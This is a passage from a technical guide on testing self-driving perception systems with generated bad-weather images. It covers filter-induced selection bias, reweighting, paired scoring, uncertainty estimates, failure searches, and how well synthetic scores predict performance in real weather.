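The best correction is to choose source photographs from the roads where the vehicle will drive, taken on overcast winter days if possible. Even a few hundred real bad-weather frames from the company's logs can show how many cyclists, umbrellas and lit headlights to expect. The tester can then give more weight to edited images with similar traffic. If no edited image contains an umbrella, weighting can't help, and the tester has to add umbrellas by another method.

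### How filtering lowers the failure rate

A filter should remove images with deleted cars or impossible tornadoes. But a judge may also find an image unconvincing because fog hides nearly everything in it, and a detector is likely to fail on that image.

Suppose a generator produces 600 images of moderate fog and 400 of severe fog, each with one pedestrian. A filter then keeps 90% of the moderate images and 40% of the severe ones.

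| | Generated | Misses | Kept | Misses among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fog | 600 | 60 (10%) | 540 | 54 |
| Severe fog | 400 | 200 (50%) | 160 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 700 | 134 (19%) |

Within each kind of fog, the detector misses the same share of pedestrians as before. Its overall miss rate falls from 26% to 19% only because severe fog now makes up 23% of the set instead of 40%.

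Acceptance rates differ this much in practice. Gurbindo and colleagues removed 29.8% of their fog edits of real photographs but only 2.6% of their night edits. If they had started with equal numbers of each, fog's share of the combined set would have fallen from 50% to 42%. A filter can also raise the failure rate, for instance if a jury rejects drizzle because it doesn't look enough like rain.

The worst selection bias comes from filtering on a perception model's errors, as Gen4Seg does when it drops pixels with unusually high loss.

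Suppose a test set has 100 cars in heavy snow, all correctly drawn. The system under test misses 20. The network in the filter fails on 25, including 15 of those 20, so the filter drops all 25. That leaves 75 cars and 5 misses, and the miss rate falls from 20% to 7%. The more closely the filter's network resembles the system under test, the more of that system's failures the filter will remove. Gen4Seg also drops pixels with unusually low loss, which offsets some of the bias, but the two effects may not balance.

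### Weighting by inverse acceptance

Survey researchers have a similar problem when some groups answer a questionnaire less often than others. They give each answer a weight of one divided by its group's response rate. A tester can do the same with acceptance rates:

weighted miss rate = Σ_i (ℓ_i / a_i) / Σ_i (1 / a_i)

The sums run over the images the filter kept, and a_i is the acceptance rate of image i's group. In the fog example, each moderate image counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times and each severe image counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. The weighted misses total 54/0.9 + 80/0.4 = 260 and the weighted images total 540/0.9 + 160/0.4 = 1,000, which restores the miss rate of 26%.

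Weighting the groups works only if the images kept in each group are typical of it. Suppose the filter had kept the clearest severe images, so that the detector missed 64 of the 160 instead of 80. The weighted misses would be 60 + 160 = 220, giving a miss rate of 22% when the true rate is still 26%. Splitting the severe images into smaller groups, for example by pedestrian size or measured visibility, can help. But if the filter uses a perception model's errors, two images with the same pedestrian size and visibility can still have different chances of being kept because one is harder for the model.

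Weighting also fails when the filter rejects every image in a group, since there are none left to weight. If only a few remain, the result becomes unstable. If only 4 of 400 severe images remained, each would count 100 times, and one additional miss would raise the overall miss rate by 10 percentage points.

A random sample of the rejected images can fix some of these problems. In the version with 64 misses, the filter rejected 240 severe images, and the detector would have missed the pedestrian in 136 of them. The tester doesn't know the 136, but can estimate it by running the detector on 60 of the 240 images, chosen at random. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 34, the estimate for all 240 is 34/60 × 240 = 136. Adding the 64 known misses gives 200 misses in 400 images, which is the correct miss rate of 50%.

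Before running the detector, testers should sort the sampled rejects into defective images and images that are valid but hard. They must leave defective images out of the calculation, because missing a pedestrian who was deleted from the image isn't a perception failure. If 15 of the 60 sampled rejects are defective, only about 180 of the 240 rejects belong in the total. The valid rejects can also go back into the test set, weighted for the share of rejects sampled.

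### Weighting by weather records

Inverse acceptance restores the mix that the tester prompted, which may be far from real weather. In the example, 40% of the fog images showed severe fog. Suppose weather records show that only 10% of the fleet's driving in fog is in severe fog. Suppose also that the detector's true miss rates on real images are 8% in moderate fog and 45% in severe fog, though the tester can't know these rates without real test images.

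| Score | Share of severe fog | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept images, unweighted | 23% | 19.1% |
| Weighted by inverse acceptance | 40% | 26.0% |
| Weighted by weather records | 10% | 14.0% |
| Real images | 10% | 11.7% |

The unweighted score is 7.4 percentage points too high. The filter lowered it by 6.9 points, prompt choice raised it by 12.0, and the generator raised it by 2.3. Correcting only for the filter would have made the score less accurate, because the filter's error offset part of the error from prompt choice.

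When the weather groups are the same as the acceptance groups, the tester can weight each group's miss rate by its weather share and skip the inverse weights. Inverse weights are still useful within a group, for instance when the filter rejects more images with small pedestrians.

The weather records should cover the times and places the fleet actually drove. An airport's count of foggy hours includes nights when the fleet was parked, and it can miss fog that never reached the airport. Matching the fleet's driving hours with the nearest weather readings is more reliable. Weather stations don't record glare, but a program can estimate it by calculating the sun's direction from the time and route and combining that with cloud records. The result should be reported as a range to show the remaining uncertainty. For example, if severe fog could make up 5% to 15% of driving in fog, the weighted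 miss rate ranges from 12% to 16%.

A weighted average can also hide dangerous failures in a rare condition. If sandstorms make up 0.1% of driving and the miss rate in them rises from 10% to 100%, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. Reports should therefore include the miss rate for each condition alongside the average.

### When curated images work better

Some of the evidence doesn't favour keeping more images. Loiseau and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to paint 42 kinds of out-of-place object, such as armchairs, penguins and bathtubs, into Cityscapes photographs. The pipeline produced 23,040 images, and people picked 656 of the best, leaving out pictures with clashing colours or partial objects, such as an animal's head without a body.

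The team measured how well the 40 segmentation networks flagged the objects as unfamiliar, and compared the results with those on real photographs of strange objects on roads. The correlation was around 0.8 across several measures with the 656 curated images, and somewhat weaker with all 23,040. For the networks' average uncertainty over the object, it was 0.94 with either set.

This is good evidence for removing defective images, since a network's reaction to a floating head has little to do with real roads, but it is weaker evidence for filtering weather images. A well-drawn armchair in clear air is usually easy to see, whereas a perfectly drawn pedestrian in dense fog can be almost invisible. Curators who choose the best-looking fog images may therefore discard valid images of barely visible pedestrians along with the defective ones.

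A correlation also can't detect an error that all the detectors share. Suppose three detectors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians on real roads, and a filter lowers their measured miss rates to 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is 1, although every measured rate is half what it should be. Curated images may therefore be good enough for choosing between detectors but not for estimating how often one fails.

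### A checklist for selection bias

1. Before writing prompts, record which roads, hours and weather the failure rate should describe, and where the weather shares come from.
2. For each condition and severity, report how many images were requested, generated and accepted, with the reasons for rejection.
3. Write the rejection rules in terms of specific defects, such as a missing car or a misplaced shadow. "Unclear" is not a sufficient reason in a fog test.
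4. Keep the system under test, and models similar to it, out of the filter.
5. Have people sort a random sample of rejects from every condition, then run the detector on those that are valid but hard.
6. Use at least two generators and report their scores separately.
7. Vary place names and prompt languages, save any rewritten prompts, and check whether the streets and traffic actually change.
8. Compare severity, road types and traffic with real frames from the logs.
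9. Reweight by weather records, and publish the unweighted score and the rate for each condition alongside the weighted one.
10. Keep images from a deliberate search for failures out of the average, because such a search selects on the outcome by design.

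## Running the test and reading the scores

Once a tester has chosen and weighted the images, running the perception system on them may take only minutes. Deciding what to compare the scores with is harder, because a low score on foggy images can come from the fog, the generator or the street.

### Three versions of each photograph

A tester who edits real photographs should score three versions of each one:

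1. the clear original
2. a copy that has passed through the generator with no change of weather
3. the weather edit

The original image, the copy and the edit should have the same size, file compression and labels, and the system should use the same settings for each. The drop in score from the original to the copy shows how much the generator itself lowers the score, and the drop from the copy to the edit estimates the effect of the weather.

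The Gen4Seg tests show why the copy matters. The earlier figures came from Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs. This table adds a second collection, COCO, and gives the mIoU, in percent, averaged over the same 13 networks.

| Images | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Recreated without a change | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Weather edit | 79.64 | 37.47 |

Weather accounts for 3.55 of the 4.79 points lost on Pascal and 6.42 of the 7.11 lost on COCO. Yin and colleagues call the generator's effect negligible next to that of the edits, which is fair for the averages but not for every network. Measured against the Pascal originals, the networks X-Decoder and Mask2Former both lose about 2.7 points in bad weather. Measured against the recreated images, Mask2Former loses 2.2 points and X-Decoder loses nothing. (X-Decoder's two scores match to the second decimal, so one of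 them may be a copying error.)

*SceneCrafter* (2025), which presents an editor for multi-camera driving scenes, describes a similar check. A segmentation network behaved much the same on real and generated images, and a 3D detector performed "surprisingly well" on the generated ones. But a tester needs figures for each class. When FrozenDrive regenerated clear nuScenes scenes, AP for bicycles fell by three-quarters.

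The copy is an imperfect baseline because a heavy snow edit redraws far more of the picture. Any damage the generator causes only when it changes something is still attributed to the weather. A harmless edit, such as turning a blue sky pale grey, would give a stricter baseline.

### Comparing results object by object

Because the copy and the edit show the same objects, the tester can compare results for each one. Suppose the photographs contain 400 visible pedestrians, and the detector finds 360 in the copies and 320 in the foggy edits. It finds 310 in both, loses 50 in the fog, finds 10 only in the fog and misses 30 in both. Recall falls by 10 percentage points. Fog rarely makes a person easier to see, so the 10 gains are probably random changes in confidence near the cut-off, and so are some of the 50 losses.

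Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With b losses, c gains and n objects, the standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error here is 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. With two unrelated sets of 400 pedestrians, the standard error would be 2.5 points. Both standard errors assume that the pedestrians are independent, which is not quite true of people in the same photograph.

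These counts depend on a confidence threshold, which should be the one the vehicle uses. AP covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many people the deployed system would miss. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tried to keep the average share of objects that the detector YOLOv8x missed per image below 20%. On DAWN's real photographs, the detector missed an average of 25.1% in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

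Objects were much harder to detect at night. On BDD100K, detectors using a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the 20% limit on misses produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to drive with. A test report should therefore always give both misses and false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues choose the highest threshold that satisfies

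n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

R is the average miss share on n calibration images. With 200 images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.6%. This keeps the expected miss share on new images within the limit, but only if they come from the same source as the calibration images, so a threshold set on generated fog isn't guaranteed to meet the limit on real fog.

### Reporting by condition, class and distance

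The tester should also report scores by object class and distance within each condition. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest drop in mAP occurred at night and was 62.90% of the clear-weather score. Buses were the most sensitive class, and cars were among the least sensitive.

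The bus result is much less certain than the car result because the ACDC images Mahin and colleagues used contain far fewer buses. There are 23 buses and 2,134 cars in fog, and 57 buses and 2,000 cars at night. Every score should appear next to the number of objects it is based on. Mahin and colleagues also count any improvement as a drop of zero. Random variation alone would then produce a positive average drop even if weather had no effect on a class, so it is better to keep the negative values.

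Distance matters most in fog. The earlier example might break down like this in fog with 100 metres of visibility:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Found in copies | Found in fog | Drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 100 | 98 | 96 | 2 points |
| 20–40 m | 150 | 140 | 125 | 10 points |
| Over 40 m | 150 | 122 | 99 | 15 points |

A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming one second to react and firm braking. The two pedestrians the detector lost at under 20 metres may therefore be more serious than the 23 it lost at over 40 metres. The overall 10-point drop would also change if the source photographs contained more distant people, even with the same detector.

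### Measuring uncertainty

More images don't always mean more evidence. If a tester makes four foggy versions of each of 300 photographs, the 1,200 images still show only 300 streets. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van is likely to be hard to find in all four. Resampling by source photograph, a form of bootstrapping, takes account of this:

1. Draw 300 photographs at random from the 300, replacing each one after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
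2. Include every version of each photograph drawn.
3. Recalculate the drop in score from the copies to the edits.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrapping can give an uncertainty range for AP and mIoU, whose standard errors have no simple formula. For video, the tester should resample whole drives. The range doesn't include uncertainty about the generator, which is another reason to report each generator's scores separately.

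If a test produces no failures, bootstrapping gives a confidence interval of zero width, because the resamples contain no failures either. Suppose a system finds the nearest pedestrian in all 500 of 500 independent images. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives approximately the same limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 images without a miss.

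The 0.6% limit applies only to images that these photographs, prompts, generator and filter would produce. It doesn't limit the miss rate in real fog. It also assumes that the results for the 500 images are independent. If the images came from only 50 photographs, and all versions of a photograph succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 5.8%.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) set limits on the share of false detections that a lidar-based car detector could accept, and tested whether thresholds chosen in one condition still met those limits in another. When they counted each frame as independent, some thresholds chosen in clear weather clearly broke the limit in rain. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough recordings to show that any of the limits was met. They conclude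 that a limit met in one condition must be retested in another. They also found that thresholds that did meet the limit after a change in conditions rejected most of the correct detections.

Detailed reporting also produces false positives. Splitting the scores by 24 combinations of conditions, four object classes and three distances gives 288 results. Even if the weather had no effect, about 14 of them would look significant at the 95% level. The tester should name the most important comparisons in advance and check any surprises on new photographs.

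### Cityscape-Adverse, a complete run

Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) applied most of these steps to a driving dataset in *Cityscape-Adverse*. They used CosXLEdit, an instruction-based image editor built on Stable Diffusion XL, to make eight versions of each of the 500 validation photographs in Cityscapes. They wrote short instructions, such as "change the weather to rainy", added "photo-realistic" at the end, and used a guidance scale of 5 to 7. People then removed images in which the edit had altered the street, but kept those with odd colours if the main objects were still recognizable. Of the 4,000 images, 3,920 passed.

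The team tested six segmentation networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images. Three were convolutional networks (DeepLabV3+, ICNet and DDRNet), which analyse small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine the results. The other three were transformers (SegFormer, SETR and Mask2Former), which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Each group averaged about 79% mIoU on the original images. The table shows how many points they lost.

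| Version | Images accepted | Drop, convolutional | Drop, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 99.0% | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Foggy | 95.6% | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Spring | 98.6% | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Autumn | 93.2% | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Snow | 97.6% | 52.1 | 21.8 |
| Sunny | 100% | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| Night | 100% | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Dawn | 100% | 15.3 | 7.6 |

Transformers did better in every version. The gap was largest in snow, where DeepLabV3+ fell from 79.6% to 22.3% and Mask2Former only from 82.6% to 62.8%.

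Oddly, the "sunny" edits lowered scores more than turning day into night did, even though Cityscapes already consists of daytime photographs taken in fair weather. Hard shadows may explain part of the drop, but the editor may also have changed colours and textures in ways that confused the networks. Suryanto and colleagues didn't score edited copies with the weather left unchanged, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Averaged over the six networks, scores fell by 7.2 points with the spring edits, which mostly alter plants, and by 9.8 with fog. If the spring figure is a rough guide to the drop caused by the editing itself, the fog accounts for only 2 or 3 points.

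Some of the drop in scores on snowy images comes from the labels. IoU for "terrain", which covers grass and soil, fell from 64.8% to 5.4% because snow had buried the grass but the labels still marked it as terrain. People also filtered the images in only a single pass, and the team acknowledges that some bad ones may have slipped through. The images they rejected included foggy scenes in which parts of a person had turned into mist.

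Later work filled some of these gaps. Gen4Seg added the recreated copies, and *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* replaced a single "foggy" or "snowy" version with the nine strengths described earlier. Its method, ALONSO, adds the weather to 7,481 KITTI photographs by formula rather than by prompt. At full strength, the fog limits visibility to 50 metres. A detector passes the test if its F1 score for vehicles reaches 0.65, where F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so both misses and false alarms lower the score.

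In clear weather, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. With half-strength fog and the strongest darkness, the order reversed. RT-DETR-L passed with 0.667 and Faster R-CNN with 0.663, while YOLO11s failed with 0.643. Over all 4,201 combinations of weather and light, the detectors ranked as they had in clear weather, with YOLO11s passing 3,007, Faster R-CNN 2,266 and RT-DETR-L 489. Using one detector's results to predict where another would pass was wrong 34.5% of the time, so each detector needs its own test.

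### Testing a car that steers

Scores on separate pictures don't show what the car would do. The car may recover from a steering error in the next frame, or the error may move it to a position where every later frame is unfamiliar. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine the frames that follow.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, added an image generator to a driving simulation loop. The simulator renders the road, the generator changes its appearance, and a driving network steers based on the changed image. The simulator then moves the car and renders the next view. The team tested four networks built only to keep the car in its lane.

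They compared three editing strategies. Instruction editing with InstructPix2Pix changes the whole picture. Inpainting repaints everything except the road, whose exact outline the simulator supplies. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then partly redraws the whole picture, using its edges as a guide, so that the road blends in better.

The team defined 52 conditions, including dust storms, times of day, landscapes and cities, but drove in only nine of them. They excluded rain and snow because a slippery road changes the correct way to steer, while the generator changes only how the road looks. The reason is sound, but the exclusion leaves out two of the conditions that testers most want to examine.

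The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, too slow for driving. The team therefore trained a small CycleGAN to imitate each combination of strategy and condition, which cut the time to 12 milliseconds.

An automatic validator compared the outline of the road before and after each edit and rejected the image if the two differed too much. To check the validator, the team asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images and got a clear verdict on 87. The validator had wrongly accepted 3 of these (3%) and wrongly rejected 16 (18%). It had accepted 51 of the 87, so about 6% of the accepted images had a changed road. With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

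In 108 simulated drives, the cars left the lane or hit something 600 times. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Strategy | Images the validator rejected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

Instruction editing produced the most failures, 411, compared with 31 from the simulator's own weather and lighting settings, but people also rated its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the driving networks even when the road is correct. Instruction editing caused 35 failures in sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, which closely resemble the training images. Some of its failures are therefore probably due to the generator, so a high count is no reason to prefer a strategy.

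Some of the failures were meaningful, however. When the team retrained the networks with the edited images, failures and poor driving in the simulator's own conditions fell by an average of 35.2%.

The team also tried the method in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, a more complete driving system that uses three cameras and lidar. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with the edited images, but had no infractions or collisions with the unedited ones. The validator checked the shape of traffic lights but apparently not their colour, so a tester would need to confirm that the red lamps still looked red in the edited images. The lidar data stayed clean even in the dust storm.

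### Estimating a rate or searching for failures

The tests described so far choose images without regard to whether the system fails on them. A tester can instead search for failures directly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the probability, because doing so also reveals individual failures and which of them is most likely. By contrast, searches for a single failure tend to keep finding the same one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

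Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate a failure rate. It corrects the result the same way weighting by weather records does, so the tester has to know how common each kind of image is in the test and on the road. Nobody can calculate those frequencies for images that a search has steered toward a detector's mistakes.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, describe such a search. Their pipeline, AUTHENTICATION, keeps a real car or truck and generates new scenery around it. At each denoising step, a program calculates how the detector's error L would change if the noise ε changed slightly. It then moves the noise in the direction that increases the error:

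ε_new = ε + α · ∂L/∂ε

The step size α sets how strongly the search steers the generator towards versions of the scene that the detector is likely to get wrong. The text prompt still specifies fog or glare.

In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the vehicle, misclassified it or reported objects that weren't there. A search with a larger step size or more attempts could raise this percentage without any change in the detector, and a less effective search could lower it. The percentage therefore can't be converted into a failure rate for real fog, or even for ordinary generated fog.

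Zarei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain the failures from heat maps of the image areas that influenced the detector. They deliberately didn't tell it whether the detector had failed. GPT-4o described the pictures well but suggested errors in most of the images where the detector made none. For car images without a failure, it correctly left out a given type of error only 17% of the time. A tester should treat such explanations as ideas to check. The team's own inspection suggests that low contrast, fog and autumn leaves are worth testing.

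In *Risk-aware diffusion model for generating extreme weather scenarios and safety evaluation*, Tu et al. (2026) search weather settings instead of images. Their diffusion model generates 13 weather measurements, such as wind speed and rainfall, for driving tests in CARLA. After each round, a separate program predicts which settings are riskiest, the simulator tests those, and the results guide the next round. In the end, 85.2% of the generated settings had a predicted risk above 0.6, compared with 2.5% for the baseline.

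That comparison is partly circular, because the training rewarded the generator for raising the predicted risk. The simulated collisions are better evidence. The collision rates of three driving algorithms rose from 8–12% in the baseline's weather to 25–30% in the generator's. But the search had moved far from normal weather. Its average wind speed was 35 metres per second, which is hurricane force. The collision rates therefore apply to a mix of storms that an ordinary fleet would almost never drive in.

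Search results are most useful as a source of new test conditions. If a search finds that the detector missed several cars against yellow leaves in fog, the tester can first check that the images are sound and that the detector finds the cars in unchanged copies. The tester can then generate a few hundred foggy autumn scenes, without steering the generator toward misses, and measure the miss rate on those.

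ALONSO shows that a search can also choose which conditions to test without choosing individual images. At each step, it picks the combination of weather and light that is expected to settle the largest number of uncertain pass-or-fail results, then scores the detector on all the photographs at that setting. For three weather factors, it tested an average of 69 of the 729 combinations to map where a detector passes.

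### Driving models that read images and text

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to answer questions about the road or recommend an action. These models need an additional test because they can give sensible advice without using the image. For example, "slow down" is usually a safe answer to a question about rain.

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six small open models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Accuracy on the weather part ranged from 60.1% to 78.3%. The lowest-scoring model, Moondream, answered correctly 76.0% of the time when the right answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no". These figures imply that about 54% of the right answers were "no", so a program that always said "no" would have scored only about six points lower than Moondream. SmolVLM was biased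 toward "no" instead, with 43.8% accuracy when the right answer was "yes" and 85.8% when it was "no".

The team tested whether the models used the image by replacing it with a blank one. The models often still gave confident driving advice, although some refused to answer. The paper's main text gives no figures for this result, but a tester should report the scores with both the real image and the blank one. If a model scores 76% with the real image and 70% with the blank one, the image adds only 6 percentage points. Because a blank image is an unusual input, a tester should also try a photograph of a different street in different weather. A model that uses the image should change its answers to match the new photograph.

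The team also turned 24 clear scenes into fog, rain and snow and counted how often the models' answers changed. Moondream changed 13.4% of its answers, the lowest rate, and PaliGemma changed 39.3%, the highest. Moondream's answers were only 80.0% consistent when the question was reworded, so wording seems to have affected it more than the weather did. All six models did worse when the question contained a "not". Guessing would give about 50% on such questions, and five models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%. Only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better, at 73.4%. Larger and newer models may do better on all these tests.

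A high rate of changed answers isn't necessarily good. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not about whether there is a traffic light in plain view, so the tester needs to write down the correct answer for each version of the scene. Suppose fog should change the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model changes 30 answers, 20 of them correctly. Its rate of 30% is close to the average in the study, but it has missed half of the changes the fog required and made 10 that it shouldn't have.

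## Whether scores on synthetic weather predict performance in real weather

A detector that misses 15% of pedestrians in generated fog might miss 5% or 40% in real fog. To find out, testers must run the same systems on both kinds of image and compare the results. The comparison can support three separate claims: that the systems rank in the same order on synthetic images as on real ones, that their miss rates are about the same, and that they make the same individual errors, so that a detector that misses a cyclist in a generated scene would also miss her in a similar real one.

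Any of these can hold without the others. A ranking can be perfect even when every measured miss rate is half what it should be, as in the earlier example of three detectors. Suppose instead that a detector sees the same 100 pedestrians in real and generated fog and misses 20 each time. The miss rate is exactly right, but if only four pedestrians are missed both times, as expected by chance, the generated images don't help predict which people the detector will miss in real fog.

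*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares results on real and synthetic images for a related task, finding debris on roads in drone images. Of four systems, Gemini ranked first on both the real and the synthetic images in all 10,000 random resamplings. The order of the other three was less stable. The full ranking matched the one on real images in 71% of subsets of 76 drawn from the 200 synthetic images. All four systems scored lower and produced more false alarms on the synthetic images, so neither their score levels nor their pattern of failures matched those on the real images.

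### Forty segmentation networks in real and generated weather

Loiseau and colleagues, whose results for Indian roads and out-of-place objects were discussed earlier, provide the most thorough evidence on ranking for road weather. They made the weather images the same way as the Indian road images, but added "in fog", "in rain", "in snow" or "in night" to the captions. They had trained their ControlNet only on Cityscapes, so the generator's driving-specific training included no bad weather. They scored the same 40 networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on these images and on the real images in ACDC.

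The table gives the correlation between the networks' mIoU on synthetic images and on real ones. TSIT is an image-translation network trained on real bad-weather images, and the fog simulator is a physical model.

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| TSIT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – |
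| Fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 |

These figures should be compared with a baseline, because a network that does well in one condition tends to do well in others. The networks' scores on the original clear photographs had a correlation of 0.78 with their scores in real fog, so the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted performance in fog no better than the clear photographs did. For performance at night, scores on the clear photographs had less than half the correlation that scores on the generated images had.

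A correlation r is easier to judge when converted to the chance that two randomly chosen networks rank in the same order on both sets. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.85 means about 82% of pairs rank in the same order, and 0.89 means 85%. Clear-weather scores would correctly predict the order at night for fewer than 64% of pairs. But random pairs include very unequal networks, such as the small MobileNetV3 and the large SegFormer-B5, so a team choosing between two close finalists can expect worse odds.

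The correlations are also not precise to two decimal places. If the 40 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.85 would be 0.73 to 0.92. But eight of them are versions of SegFormer, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Correlations for single classes were mostly lower than for the average across classes. In fog, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation was 0.73 for cars, 0.56 for people, 0.27 for riders and 0.25 for motorcycles. At night it was 0.72 for people but 0.32 for buses. A tester who needs the best network for cyclists in fog therefore can't rely on the overall correlation.

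Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 synthetic images were enough for a stable correlation between synthetic and real scores. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 photographs, so larger synthetic sets reuse the same street layouts, which may partly explain why the results stop changing. The 500-image figure applies to ranking networks by mIoU, and estimating how often one network misses a rare class takes many more images.

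The study also gives a reason to distrust image-similarity scores when choosing a generator. The fog simulator's images had an FID of 182.8 from real ACDC fog, barely better than the 184.8 of unedited clear photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a much better FID of 163.3, but its images ranked the networks less accurately than the simulator's did. By FID, TSIT's rain was further from real rain than the clear photographs were, but it still reached a correlation of 0.84. FID apparently reflects differences that matter little to a segmentation network, such as those in street layout between Cityscapes and ACDC.

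### What the calibration result supports

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated images to correct the networks' confidence. When a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the pixels it labels with 80% confidence are labeled correctly. In bad weather, networks are often too confident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence in the leading class is 88%. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 73% without changing the chosen class.

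The team chose T using generated images and measured the calibration error on real ones. The error fell for 90% of the networks at night, 92.5% in fog, 95% in snow and 100% in rain. Choosing T with real bad-weather images reduced the error further, while choosing it with clear-weather Cityscapes images gave distinctly worse results than using generated ones.

They then asked ChatGPT for cities and weather that would represent the whole world, and used its answers as prompts. The list included Cairo, Moscow, hurricane, sandstorm and tornado. With 64 images per prompt, calibration improved for every network in all four ACDC conditions. When they removed the rain prompts, calibration still improved for every network in real rain.

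The authors see this as a sign that the method generalizes. The result is useful to someone who only wants better confidence values, but it is weak evidence about generated rain. If images of Cairo and sandstorms can replace images of rain, the correction may need only images that differ from the training data, and the rain in them need not look or behave like rain. The measure is also coarse because it only counts how many networks improved. Once all of them have, it can't show whether rain prompts would have helped more.

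### The older objection: synthetic robustness did not carry over

Earlier research on image classifiers was much more discouraging. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Some test sets contained photographs altered with noise, blur or rule-based fog and snow. Others contained unaltered photographs collected differently from the training data.

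Their main point is that a comparison has to account for ordinary accuracy. Suppose network A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a harder one, and network B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the harder test, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ reach on the harder test. A positive ρ means the network is more accurate on the harder test than expected from its acc₁.

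By this measure, robustness to the altered images had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set. For images altered by adversarial attacks, tiny changes calculated to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05. Networks hardened against synthetic damage mostly had no advantage on natural photographs.

Loiseau and colleagues reply that generators have improved enough to make virtual tests meaningful, but they agree that simple filters are inadequate. In their comparison, a standard fog filter gave a correlation of 0.70 with real fog, lower than the 0.78 from leaving the photographs clear. SDXL gave 0.89, well above both.

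The reply is incomplete, because their correlations don't remove ordinary accuracy as Taori's do. A rough version of that control is possible. Partial correlation measures how well two scores agree when a third is held fixed. Let s be the correlation of the synthetic scores with the real ones, and c the correlation of the clear scores with the real ones. If s is larger than c, and c isn't negative, the partial correlation can't be lower than

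√((s² − c²) / (1 − c²))

For night, with s = 0.85 and c below 0.43, the partial correlation is at least 0.81. For SDXL's fog, with s = 0.89 and c = 0.78, it is at least 0.68. For Stable Diffusion 1.5's fog, s is smaller than c, so the partial correlation could be zero. Taori's objection therefore holds against the Stable Diffusion 1.5 fog result, the weakest of these, but the night result remains strong.

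Another difference is that Taori's natural test sets weren't about weather. There is no obvious reason why a network's performance on images with a fog filter should predict its performance on new, ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues allow that performance under particular synthetic changes may predict performance under particular natural ones.

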